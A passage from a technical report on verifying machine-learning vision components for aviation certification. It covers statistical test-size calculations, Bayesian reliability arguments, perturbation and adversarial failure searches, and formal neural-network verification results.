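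Recorded conditions can also be wrong. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a scaling error that records an altitude of 20,000 feet, well outside the ODD, as an ordinary-looking 2,000 feet. Such errors are hard to spot from the values alone, so the developer should check the recorded values against an independent source.

A factor missing from the ODD is harder to find. In Kaakai and colleagues' take-off example, the ODD consists of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). Mach number also depends on air temperature, which is not in the ODD. On a warmer day the model receives an input that is inside the ODD but wrong for the conditions, and it gives a wrong answer. A runtime monitor may not help, because a developer who knew to monitor the missing factor would have included it in the ODD.

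The developer can look for missing factors by checking whether the misses within a cell cluster by airport, camera, month or anything else on record. If one airport accounts for most of the misses on clear days, some feature of that airport should be added to the list. Coverage measures provide another check. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two that de Gelder and colleagues developed for automated vehicles. One measures how much of the ODD the recordings cover, and the other measures how much of the recorded driving fits the developer's catalogue of scenarios. Recordings that fit no scenario are a sign that the catalogue is incomplete.

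Simulated images can fill cells that would take years to fill with real ones, but a network may respond differently to the two. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to images of stop signs, the miss rate rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. This increase is a good reason to collect real images of snow, but it does not establish the miss rate in real snow, because some of the misses may be due to how the software draws snowflakes.

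The best way to check the simulator is to recreate real recordings in it, with the same sign, position, weather and light, and compare the network's answers on each pair of real and simulated images. Comparing only the overall miss rates can be misleading. Suppose the network misses 20 of 200 real images and 20 of their 200 simulated copies, but misses both images in only 4 pairs. Chance alone would produce about 2 such pairs. The simulator therefore hardly reproduces whatever makes the real signs hard to detect, and its results for a condition with no real images would be unreliable.

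## Working out what a test result shows

Suppose a tester runs the sign detector through 1,000 encounters and it confirms the sign every time. The measured failure rate is zero, but a detector that misses one sign in 1,000 on average would have a 37% chance of the same result. To judge whether the detector meets its limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, the tester has to work out which true failure rates would make the result implausible.

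### Tests with no misses, or only a few

If the component misses each sign with probability p and the encounters are independent, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of confirming all n signs. The tester sets p to the limit, 0.0002, and finds the n at which this probability falls to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The test needs 14,978 encounters, or about 15,000. At two signs per flight, that takes about 7,500 flights. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test needs about 23,000 encounters.

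Here, "95% confidence" has its classical meaning, that a component worse than the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with the Bayesian meaning, that the component has a 95% probability of meeting the limit. The Bayesian probability also depends on how plausible it was before the test that the component met the limit.

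If one miss occurs, the tester adds the probability of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, and again finds the n at which the total is 5%. The test now needs about 23,700 encounters. The table also gives the chance that a good component passes.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance of passing at half the permitted miss rate | Chance of passing at a quarter of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
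| 0 | 15,000 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% | 67% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% | 79% |
| 5 | 52,600 | 57% | 95% |

The shortest test, which allows no misses, is therefore risky for the developer. A component with half the maximum allowed miss rate would still fail it nearly four times out of five. To have a 95% chance of passing, a component would need a true miss rate of about 1 in 290,000.

The tester also has to choose the row in advance. Suppose the tester runs 15,000 encounters and, if there is one miss, extends the test to 23,700. A component exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Every further extension increases that chance. Sequential test plans allow early stopping and extensions, but the tester has to fix their rules before the first encounter.

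### The exact bound and Hoeffding's inequality

The same reasoning gives a confidence bound for any result. With k misses in n independent trials, the upper bound is the value of p that solves:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

Statisticians call this the exact binomial or Clopper-Pearson bound. The hypothetical detector in the first section missed 20 signs in 200 images, a rate of 10%. The upper bound on that rate is 14.2%, which is above the 12.4% that Pai's calculation permits in use. With 200 misses in 2,000 images, the measured rate is still 10% but the bound falls to 11.2%, so the result supports the claim. At the same measured rate, about 540 independent images would be just enough to support it.

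Pai asks for 26,393. Part of the difference is deliberate caution, because Pai uses only half of the margin between 10% and 12.4% as the tolerance, ε = 0.012, and allows a probability δ of only 0.001 that the error exceeds it. The rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent results can be from its true value:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

This formula covers errors in both directions. If only underestimates of the miss rate matter, the 2 inside the logarithm disappears and n falls to about 24,000. The exact bound needs about 6,500 images for the same tolerance and confidence. Hoeffding's inequality needs more because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, including ones that vary more than yes-or-no results with a 10% miss rate. Pai calls the figure pessimistic and suggests other methods, such as a normal approximation to the binomial.

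Because Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic, a test needs some extra images to support a per-frame limit of about 10%. For rare failures, the inequality requires too much data to be useful. Supporting a limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 after a test without a miss would take 37 million encounters instead of 15,000.

### What correlated frames are worth

All these figures assume independent trials, and frames from the same encounter are not independent. If each encounter supplies m frames, and ρ is the correlation between misses in two frames of the same encounter, N frames carry about as much information about the average miss rate as this many independent ones:

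effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 12,000 frames from 1,000 encounters with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 11 × 0.5 = 6.5 and the effective sample size is about 1,850. The detector described earlier that misses faded signs completely has a correlation of almost exactly 0.5, so this value is not extreme.

The tester would then need about 171,600 frames from 14,300 encounters to match Pai's 26,393 independent images. Testing the limit on missed signs directly takes only slightly more encounters, so the per-frame test saves very few and measures something less important.

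Encounters can be correlated too. Suppose 15,000 encounters involve only 50 different signs, with 300 passes of each. Even a correlation of 0.01 between passes of the same sign reduces the effective sample size to about 3,800. A tester can estimate the correlation by comparing miss rates between signs, but only if there are some misses. Otherwise, the tester has to argue for independence from how the encounters were collected. That argument is stronger with 50 signs on many different days than with one sign on one day, and much stronger with 5,000 signs than with 50.

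### Using the test set more than once

If a developer tests 20 unacceptable models, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Models tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones, which usually lowers this chance by an unknown amount.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% by the number of models. Each of the 20 then has to pass at 99.75% confidence, which doubles the zero-miss test to about 30,000 encounters. The number of encounters grows slowly as models are added, reaching 45,000 for 400 models. Choosing the model on the validation set and testing only that one takes fewer test encounters.

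The correction fails when the developer learns from the test. If a developer looks at the missed images and retrains the model to detect them, the next model depends on those images, and its score is weak evidence of how well it will detect new ones. Less detailed feedback reduces this problem. If the testers return only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass, the developer learns only how many attempts have failed, so counting the attempts is enough. If they return exact scores, the developer can adjust the model to the test set without seeing it.

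*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a practical way to keep test data separate for a runway detector. A separate team withholds part of the data from every collection campaign and runs each candidate model on it. The developers receive the results and perhaps a general description of the failures, but not the images. All data from a given landing goes into either the training set or the test set. These measures prevent the worst leakage, but the results and descriptions still give developers information about the test data, so the last test before approval should use flights that were not used in earlier rounds.

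Requirements for separate conditions raise a similar problem but don't always need the correction. Suppose the component has to meet a limit in each of six kinds of weather, and the tester accepts it only if it passes all six tests at 95% confidence. A component that exceeds the limit in fog has at most a 5% chance of passing the fog test, so the chance of wrongly accepting it is also at most 5%. The correction is necessary if the developer removes the conditions that the component fails from the ODD and keeps the rest, because the component may have passed some of the remaining tests by luck.

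A good component is more likely to fail when it must pass several tests. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test, it has a 53% chance of passing six and almost no chance of passing 100. More tests also require more data. Applying the limit of 2 in 10,000 separately to each of the sign classifier's 1,296 combinations of conditions would take about 19 million encounters.

### Bounds based on the training data

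Test data are expensive, so developers would like to predict a model's performance in use from its training error. Generalisation bounds are meant to make this possible. They give an upper limit on the generalisation gap that holds with a stated probability, calculated from the amount of training data and the range of models that training could have produced.

Pai suggests that the same calculation can give sample sizes for both training and test sets. For a finished model and a separate test set, it does. The training set needs a further term, because the algorithm chose the model precisely for its low error on those examples. If training could have produced any of M models, the bound has to hold for all of them at once:

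n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

A small network might have a million parameters, each stored in 32 bits. M is then 2 to the power of 32 million, and its natural logarithm is about 22 million. To meet Pai's tolerance of 0.012, the developer would need 77 billion independent training images. With a more realistic 100,000 images, the formula guarantees only that the true miss rate is at most 1,053 percentage points above the training miss rate. This bound is useless because a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

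More refined bounds can be much tighter because they replace the number of models with a measure of the models' complexity or of how far training moved the parameters from their starting point. But Bensalem and colleagues note that large networks are too complex to analyse, so even theoretical work, which is usually less rigorous than formal verification, is limited to much simpler models, such as linear ones.

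Generalisation bounds may help researchers understand why some networks generalise better than others. For verification, a separate test set is better, because the bound it gives on the network's error doesn't depend on the network's size. Both methods assume that the data come from the same distribution as the images the network will process in operation.

Bensalem and colleagues also divide a model's expected error into three parts, which can help a developer whose component fails the test. The first arises because training did not find the best parameters for the chosen network design, and the second because even the best network of that design falls short of the best possible classifier. The third, called the Bayes error, arises because some images are ambiguous. More training cannot remove it, but better data collection, such as taking sharper images, might.

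### One failure in a billion hours

The sign detector's limit is hard but feasible to test, whereas aviation's target of at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is not practical to test. Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that target would take three billion failure-free flight hours, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software during that time.

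Two papers from 1993 explain why using test data more cleverly cannot avoid this. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure.

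They examine two possible shortcuts. One is to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs reduced one program's failure probability from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. There is even less reason to expect a steady trend from a network, since retraining can change any of its answers. Zhao and colleagues object to extrapolating in a similar way from the falling rate at which human drivers take over from self-driving cars.

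The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs vote once a second, and each fails once in a million runs. If their failures are independent, two will fail together, and so outvote the third, about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the probability that the system fails in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and far more of the errors coincided than would be expected if the versions failed independently.

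A long test can also miss this dependence. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low. The same applies to a pair of neural networks, which can easily both have difficulty with fog.

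They find one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. Testing a system that receives one input a day would take only 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per input. Testing at that speed would save no time for a camera that produces ten images a second.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion about the limits of testing. If an assessor starts with no preference between failure rates and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, a Bayesian calculation gives it only a one-half probability of surviving another t hours. For the chance of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, the system must already have run for about a billion hours without failing.

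In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing cannot establish the performance required of avionics software, and asks whether the software has to be that reliable. The sign detector does not have to be, because the pilot is the main protection.

### Adding evidence from before the test

One reply to the 1993 papers is that assessors usually have some evidence before the test, such as simulation results, analysis of the design or experience with similar systems. Bayesian inference combines this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Zhao and colleagues argue that assessors tend to choose a convenient distribution containing assumptions they can't justify, and that these assumptions can largely determine the result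 when there are few or no failures.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal g. Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the limit b. After n tests without a failure, the worst case puts the whole of θ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit, where bad components are hardest to detect. Bayes' theorem then gives:

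confidence = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

The following figures assume a goal ten times stricter than the limit.

| Prior confidence that the component meets the goal | Encounters for 95% confidence in 2 misses per 10,000 | Hours for 95% confidence in one failure per billion hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16,400 | 3.3 billion |
| 75% | 10,300 | 2.1 billion |
| 90% | 4,200 | 830 million |
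| 95% | 0 | 0 |

For the sign detector, strong prior evidence could make most of the testing unnecessary. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible amount. For the billion-hour target, however, the table shows that even 90% prior confidence leaves 830 million hours of testing. The requirement becomes practical only when the prior confidence is so close to 95% that it already supports nearly the whole claim.

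The method therefore depends on where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues expect much of θ to come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that stops a car, because engineers can verify these conventionally. The sign detector has no comparable source, so its developer would have to justify 90% confidence in a miss rate of 2 in 100,000 before testing, perhaps from the record of similar detectors in service.

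Strigini (2025) warns in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable have often been wrong.

The formula also assumes that tests are independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) let the assessor allow some probability that results are correlated. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. As failure-free tests accumulate, confidence in the claim rises and then falls.

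A long run of tests without a failure can lower confidence in a system, because the tests may all have been easy or the scoring procedure may have missed failures. In the extreme case, every test is effectively the same one, and a mediocre system that passes it once will pass it a million times. Even a good system should eventually fail if the tests vary, so after a long enough perfect run, repetition becomes the more probable explanation. Confidence does not fall like this if the system might be completely free of faults, but that is not a realistic possibility for a sign detector. More of the same testing will not resolve the doubt, so the tester should look for different signs and check the scoring independently.

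The type of failure also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found, in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, that if records show when a classifier failed but not whether it missed something or raised a false alarm, even deliberately cautious use of them can produce dangerously optimistic claims. A worst-case assumption also has to fit the claim, because whether a prior is conservative depends on what the tester observed and what the assessor wants to conclude (*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, 2025).

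Collecting the missing detail can be hard. If an emergency braking system brakes and no collision follows, the safe outcome does not show whether the braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe reconstructing what would have happened without the braking, which requires simulating how other road users would have behaved.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Testers can also make rare failures occur more often in the test. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 combines thick fog with low sun, and the network misses half of the signs in those conditions. These misses add 5 in 100,000 to the overall miss rate, a quarter of the limit, but a tester who samples encounters at their natural frequency would have to simulate about 20,000 encounters to see one.

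Importance sampling tests difficult conditions more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is p(x)/q(x), the probability of the conditions in real use divided by their probability in the test. Suppose fog and low sun occur together with probability 0.0001 in real use but in half of 200 simulated encounters, and the detector misses about 50 of those 100. Each miss has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Adding the weights and dividing by 200 gives about 5 in 100,000, the correct contribution of these conditions to the overall miss rate.

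The method needs three things to be true. First, the assumed frequencies must be right. If conditions assumed to occur once in 10,000 encounters actually occur once in 1,000, their true contribution is ten times the estimated one. Second, simulated images must cause the same failures as real ones. Third, the tester must sample every region that contains failures, because the estimate omits failures in any region left unsampled.

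*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes an algorithm that searches for the conditions in which a system fails. After each simulation, it updates a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little computation and predicts where the system fails, and uses it to choose the next simulation. Some simulations test unexplored conditions, and others refine the boundary around known failures. The algorithm then estimates the failure probability by importance sampling on the surrogate. The researchers emphasise that the estimate depends largely on the assumed operating conditions, which developers should learn from recorded flights.

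Durand and colleagues applied the algorithm to their runway detector in 2023, and they describe this as its first use within a complete certification argument. Their target was one failure in 10,000 approaches. They had 3,488 real test images from only nine flights. Even nine flights without a failure would support only the claim that fewer than 28% of flights involve one, so the real images could not show whether the detector met the target.

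The test varied the distance to the runway and the angle of approach. It was deliberately stopped early, after 33 iterations, to illustrate what a developer could do after a failed test. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, which is 58 times the target, and the suggested response was to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway.

The example is a useful early demonstration of the procedure, but its estimate can't be used to answer the original question. Each simulated case uses one randomly chosen distance, so the estimate applies to a single image, while the target applies to an approach that passes through every distance. An approach could include many failed images, or it could have no harmful failure after tracking. The two-variable model also omits weather and light, which are likely to cause many of a camera-based detector's errors.

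### Splitting the claim by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, published in August 2026, take a different approach. They divide the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each, which test results and field data update over time. With r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated probability of success is:

(r + 2a) / (r + s + 2)

Here a is the success rate assumed before any data, normally 0.5, so the method starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure. It also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (r + s + 2), which shrinks as data accumulate. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often that situation occurs. If the system gives an 80% probability of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

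Herd and colleagues tested the method on a detector trained on a large set of American driving images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.08 |

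The overall figure does not reflect the poor result in fog. If the 22 cases of fog at dawn or dusk are independent, the exact upper bound on recall is 42%, which is enough to show that the detector does badly there. Herd and colleagues instead treat this condition mainly as a case of too little data, with recall that may be adequate. A better objection is that the cases may not be independent, because the method counts each person as a separate trial even when several people in one picture share the same fog.

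The method assumes that the failure rate is constant and trials are interchangeable within each situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster around something the categories omit, such as dark clothing at night, and that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one. The method also requires a complete list of situations.

Assigning results to the wrong situation could create false confidence, although the paper concludes that it does not and mostly makes the estimates less distinct. By the formulas above, moving just 1% of the clear-day results into the fog category would raise the estimated recall in fog from 25% to about 51% and cut the stated uncertainty by more than half. A developer should therefore check the labels of rare situations by hand, which is feasible because there are so few cases.

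Splitting the claim does not reduce the amount of testing that low failure rates require. After n successes and no failures in a situation, the estimated failure probability there is 1 / (n + 2). Reaching 2 in 10,000 therefore takes about 5,000 failure-free trials in that situation alone, and reaching one in a billion takes about a billion. Splitting is more useful for deciding where to test next. A situation with no test results has an estimated failure probability of 1/2, so if it accounts for one encounter in 1,000, it adds 5 in 10,000 to the overall estimate, which is more than twice the sign detector's entire limit.

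## Testing disturbed and rare inputs, and proving properties of the network

A random test sample resembles real use, so it contains few images taken through dirty lenses or on foggy nights, and it covers only images that somebody collected. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) cites DO-178C for the principle that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors. Developers therefore add perturbation tests, which alter ordinary images, and guided searches, which look for inputs that make the network fail. They can also use formal verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region, including inputs nobody has tried.

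### Disturbing images on purpose

In a perturbation test, the tester adds blur, glare, sensor noise, dirt on the lens or an object that hides part of the sign, and measures how many more signs the component misses. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, distinguishes pixel-, domain-, object-, scene- and scenario-level disturbances. For example, sensor noise acts on pixels, and a van parked in front of the sign changes the scene.

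The hard part is choosing a severity. Image software often offers a scale from 1 to 5, which has no fixed relation to conditions on a taxiway, so it is better to start from something measurable. For fog, that is visibility, roughly the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. The contrast left at a distance d is then:

contrast left = 0.05^(d / visibility)

A sign 85 metres away keeps 53% of its contrast when visibility is 400 metres, 28% when it is 200 metres and 8% when it is 100 metres. If the ODD includes visibility down to 200 metres, the tester should fade a sign at 85 metres to 28% of its contrast and a sign at 66 metres to 37%. Fading the whole picture equally would be wrong, because the tarmac just ahead of the aircraft stays clear.

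The developer can calculate blur in the same way. Suppose the camera has a 60-degree view, 4,000 pixels wide, and an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If the aircraft turns at 10 degrees a second, the image blurs across about 6 pixels, while a sign one metre wide at 85 metres spans about 41. A 20-pixel blur would require a turn of 33 degrees a second, so a failure at that setting matters little for taxiing. There is no such formula for dirt, but the developer can photograph lenses from aircraft in service before anyone cleans them and test with the dirtiest few per cent.

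The tester also has to consider how long a disturbance lasts. Sensor noise changes with every frame, but a smear on the lens stays in the same place, so the tester has to keep the same smear for the whole encounter. If the tester draws a new smear for each of the twelve images, the misses will be scattered and the confirmation step will hide most of them.

A pass criterion should state the disturbance, its severity, the limit and the confidence required. It is better to limit performance under disturbance than the drop in performance, because a network that was poor to begin with can pass a limit on the drop. EASA's study takes the first approach for a model that transcribes air traffic control instructions, with a target word error rate of 10% regardless of noise, accent and speed of speech.

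For the sign detector, the limit can come from the safety target. Suppose dirty lenses affect at most 1% of encounters, and the safety engineers allocate them a quarter of the target's 2 missed signs per 10,000. The detector can then miss at most 0.5% of the signs it encounters with a dirty lens. About 600 independent dirty-lens encounters without a miss would support this at 95% confidence. Random sampling would need about 60,000 encounters to include that many. Testers can use artificial dirt instead, but only if it causes the same misses as real dirt, which they have to check on paired images, as with simulated weather.

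### Searching for failures

A guided search uses the network's responses to choose the next input. A common method, projected gradient descent, works as follows:

1. Start from an image that the network handles correctly, and limit how far each pixel may change, for example by two brightness levels out of 255.
2. Calculate for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would lower the score of the right answer.
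3. Change every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, and cut back any change that exceeds the limit.
4. Repeat until the network fails or the steps run out, then start again from another random point within the limit.

Such searches can produce pixel patterns that no camera would record. Bensalem and colleagues review methods that avoid this by using a generative model, trained on the same kind of images, to limit the search to realistic ones. A tester can also search over physical conditions, such as the angle of the sun.

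The number of failures found is not a failure rate, because the search looks for inputs that fail, regardless of how often they occur. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three traffic sign classifiers that were right on 82% to 96% of ordinary German test images. The competition's winning tool received 45 cases, each with one image and a limit on how much it could be changed, and found a failure in 36 of them. That 80% does not measure how often the networks misread signs. The rare-event simulation described in the previous section does give a rate, because it weights each failure by its probability.

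An unsuccessful search for failures is also weak evidence that none exist. The competition includes 60 cases, some with failures deliberately hidden from gradient-based searches. A simple projected gradient descent tool found none of these failures, while the winner found 45.

Failures are most useful for showing developers which conditions to investigate. If the search shows that low sun behind a sign causes misses, developers can collect ordinary images with low sun, measure the miss rate on them and retrain the network if necessary. In the development process that Bensalem and colleagues describe, developers attempt formal verification only once the search no longer finds failures.

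### Proving a property for a whole region

Most verification tools work along these lines:

1. The engineer states an input region, such as all images that differ from a given one by at most one brightness level per pixel.
2. The engineer states an output property, such as "the detection score stays above the threshold".
3. The tool calculates the range of values that each neuron in the first layer can produce, uses those ranges to bound the second layer, and continues to the output.
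4. If every output within the final bounds has the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool looks for an actual failure, called a counterexample.
5. If it finds none, the bounds may be too loose, so it splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part.

The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer in the time allowed.

A network with two neurons is enough to show why splitting helps. Its only input, x, is a change in brightness between −1 and 1. Each neuron passes on a positive value and turns a negative one into 0:

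h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

score = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that the score stays above 0.

| Region | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Calculated range of score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x from −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| x from −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| x from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The first attempt fails because the calculation allows both neurons to output 1 at once, which is impossible. After the split, only one neuron is active in each half, and the score is at least 0.5 in both. If the formula had 0.8 instead of 1.5, the score at x = 1 would be −0.2, a real counterexample.

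Better tools often need fewer splits because they track how each neuron depends on the input. In the example, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for every x, which proves without any split that the score is at least 0.5. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in 2026 combined such straight-line bounds with splitting and ran on graphics processors.

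Splitting can still take too long. If 300 neurons can each be active or inactive within the region, splitting could produce as many as 2^300 parts to check. Small regions are easier to check because most neurons stay in one state throughout.

### Stable answers and correct answers

A proof about the region around an image normally shows that the network's answer stays the same throughout that region, not that the answer is correct. If the network misses a faded sign, it may be possible to prove that the network also misses the sign in every nearby image. Testers usually avoid this problem by starting from images that the network gets right, but then the proofs do not cover the images it gets wrong.

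The regions are also small in practical terms. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each can rise or fall by one brightness level, the region contains about 10 to the power of 1,466 images, far more than anyone could test, yet they all look the same to a person. A thin cloud passing in front of the sun would change most pixels by more than one level. But a larger region may include images in which the sign is no longer visible and "sign" is the wrong answer.

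Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove that the answer won't change under disturbances of a given size. Ladner and colleagues report it for networks trained to make such proofs easier. On small pictures of ten kinds of object, one network classified 84% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66% for changes of up to two brightness levels. Another, trained for changes of up to eight levels, classified 57% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35%. A sign detector with accuracy this low would fail its requirement even in clear weather.

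### How far the tools reached in 2025 and 2026

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, rank seven tools. They list the traffic sign classifiers, a small object detector and the large image classifier VGG16 in the extended track, which is for problems that fewer than half the teams wanted in the main one. In 2026 there were 13 tools, and all three problems were in the main track. The winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track cases in 2026. Some of its results from both tracks were:

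| Network | What can vary | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 300 neurons | 5 values describing two aircraft | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small object detector (YOLO type) | Pixels of a 52 × 52 image | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic sign detector (CCTSDB) | 2 values | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Pixels of images 30 to 64 pixels wide | 0 | 36 | 9 |
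| VGG16, 138 million parameters | Between one pixel and the whole image | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | Camera movements of about 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace network, 1.8 million parameters | 1.2 million values | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The VGG16 result shows that a proof can succeed even for a network with many parameters. Whether it succeeds also depends heavily on the size of the input region and how developers trained the network.

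The 66 proofs for the small object detector are the most relevant to the sign detector. Each shows that at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence under any permitted change to the pixels. But the designers replaced most of the original network with a much smaller one and trained it to resist such changes. Each input image has 8,112 values, about a hundredth of the number in a 512-by-512 tile in the traffic detection system described earlier.

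The time limits were 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu case, eight minutes for each traffic sign classifier case and an average of 20 minutes for VGG16. The winner proved the first few dozen ACAS Xu cases in about two seconds each. When researchers first checked these properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Work on vision-based landing has also had to simplify the task. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes a set of runway images, cites work by Kouvaros and colleagues that proves robustness properties of networks for locating the points from which an aircraft's position can be calculated. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) considers changes of viewpoint. To make the problem small enough for current tools, it shrinks runway images to 32 by 32 pixels and replaces detection with a yes-or-no answer. It counts a runway as present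 if it covers more than 25 pixels and as absent if it covers less than one. It leaves out the cases in between, which are the small, distant runways that a detector is most likely to miss.

The tools make mistakes. In the main track in 2026, NeuralSAT gave 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and the winner gave one. The organisers can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but they can detect a false proof only if somebody finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases involving vision transformers, a type of network, while the winner reported 123. The designers of that problem had removed most images with known failures, so false proofs could easily go unnoticed. An engineer who relies on a proof should repeat it with a second tool, or use one that writes out its proof for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proof output as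 a long-term goal. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer on the aircraft rounds its results.

### Aircraft states and camera pixels

Proofs are much more useful for ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading and the two speeds. An engineer can therefore write a requirement such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, do not advise 'clear of conflict'", and express it as a range for each input. A proof covers every such encounter, and a counterexample is an encounter in which the network violates the requirement.

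The large lookup tables that the network replaces provide a reference for the correct answer, which the cruising-altitude network described earlier also had. In EASA's study, the aim is for the network to fit those tables completely. The ten standard ACAS Xu properties cover only part of the possible states, but another problem in the 2026 competition requires proofs over an entire bounded state space. That problem has control systems with two to six inputs, and the winner proved 6 of the 12 cases and found counterexamples in the other 6.

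Collins Aerospace supplied networks that use 400 to 800 sensor values to estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. One type of requirement is that the estimate must not move the wrong way when certain inputs shift in a given direction. Seven tools resolved all 62 cases, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Most of these proofs hold only for inputs close to particular recordings, but the requirements make sense to an engineer.

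Nobody can state such a requirement for a camera network in pixel values. Researchers can partly avoid this difficulty by connecting a second network, which generates images, to the input of the first. In one 2026 competition problem, the generator draws a taxiway from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values that vary the surroundings, and a controller steers using the image. With only these four inputs to consider, the winner resolved all 60 cases and proved in 59 that the controller's output stayed close to a simple linear formula.

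A similar network generates an image of a vehicle at a specified distance and then estimates that distance from the image. The winner proved in 8 of 21 cases that the estimate stayed close to the specified value, and found counterexamples in 12. These proofs apply only to images the network can generate. Testing is again needed to determine whether those images cover the range of real scenes.

### Whether robustness needs its own requirement

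EASA's study treats robustness and performance on unseen data as separate verification tasks. It notes that EASA's guidance uses "robustness" to cover many kinds of changed input, including unusual conditions inside the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, and deliberate attacks.

Pai argues that all these failures belong in one failure probability, calculated over an input distribution that includes abnormal inputs at their proper frequency:

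total failure probability = part due to lack of robustness + remainder

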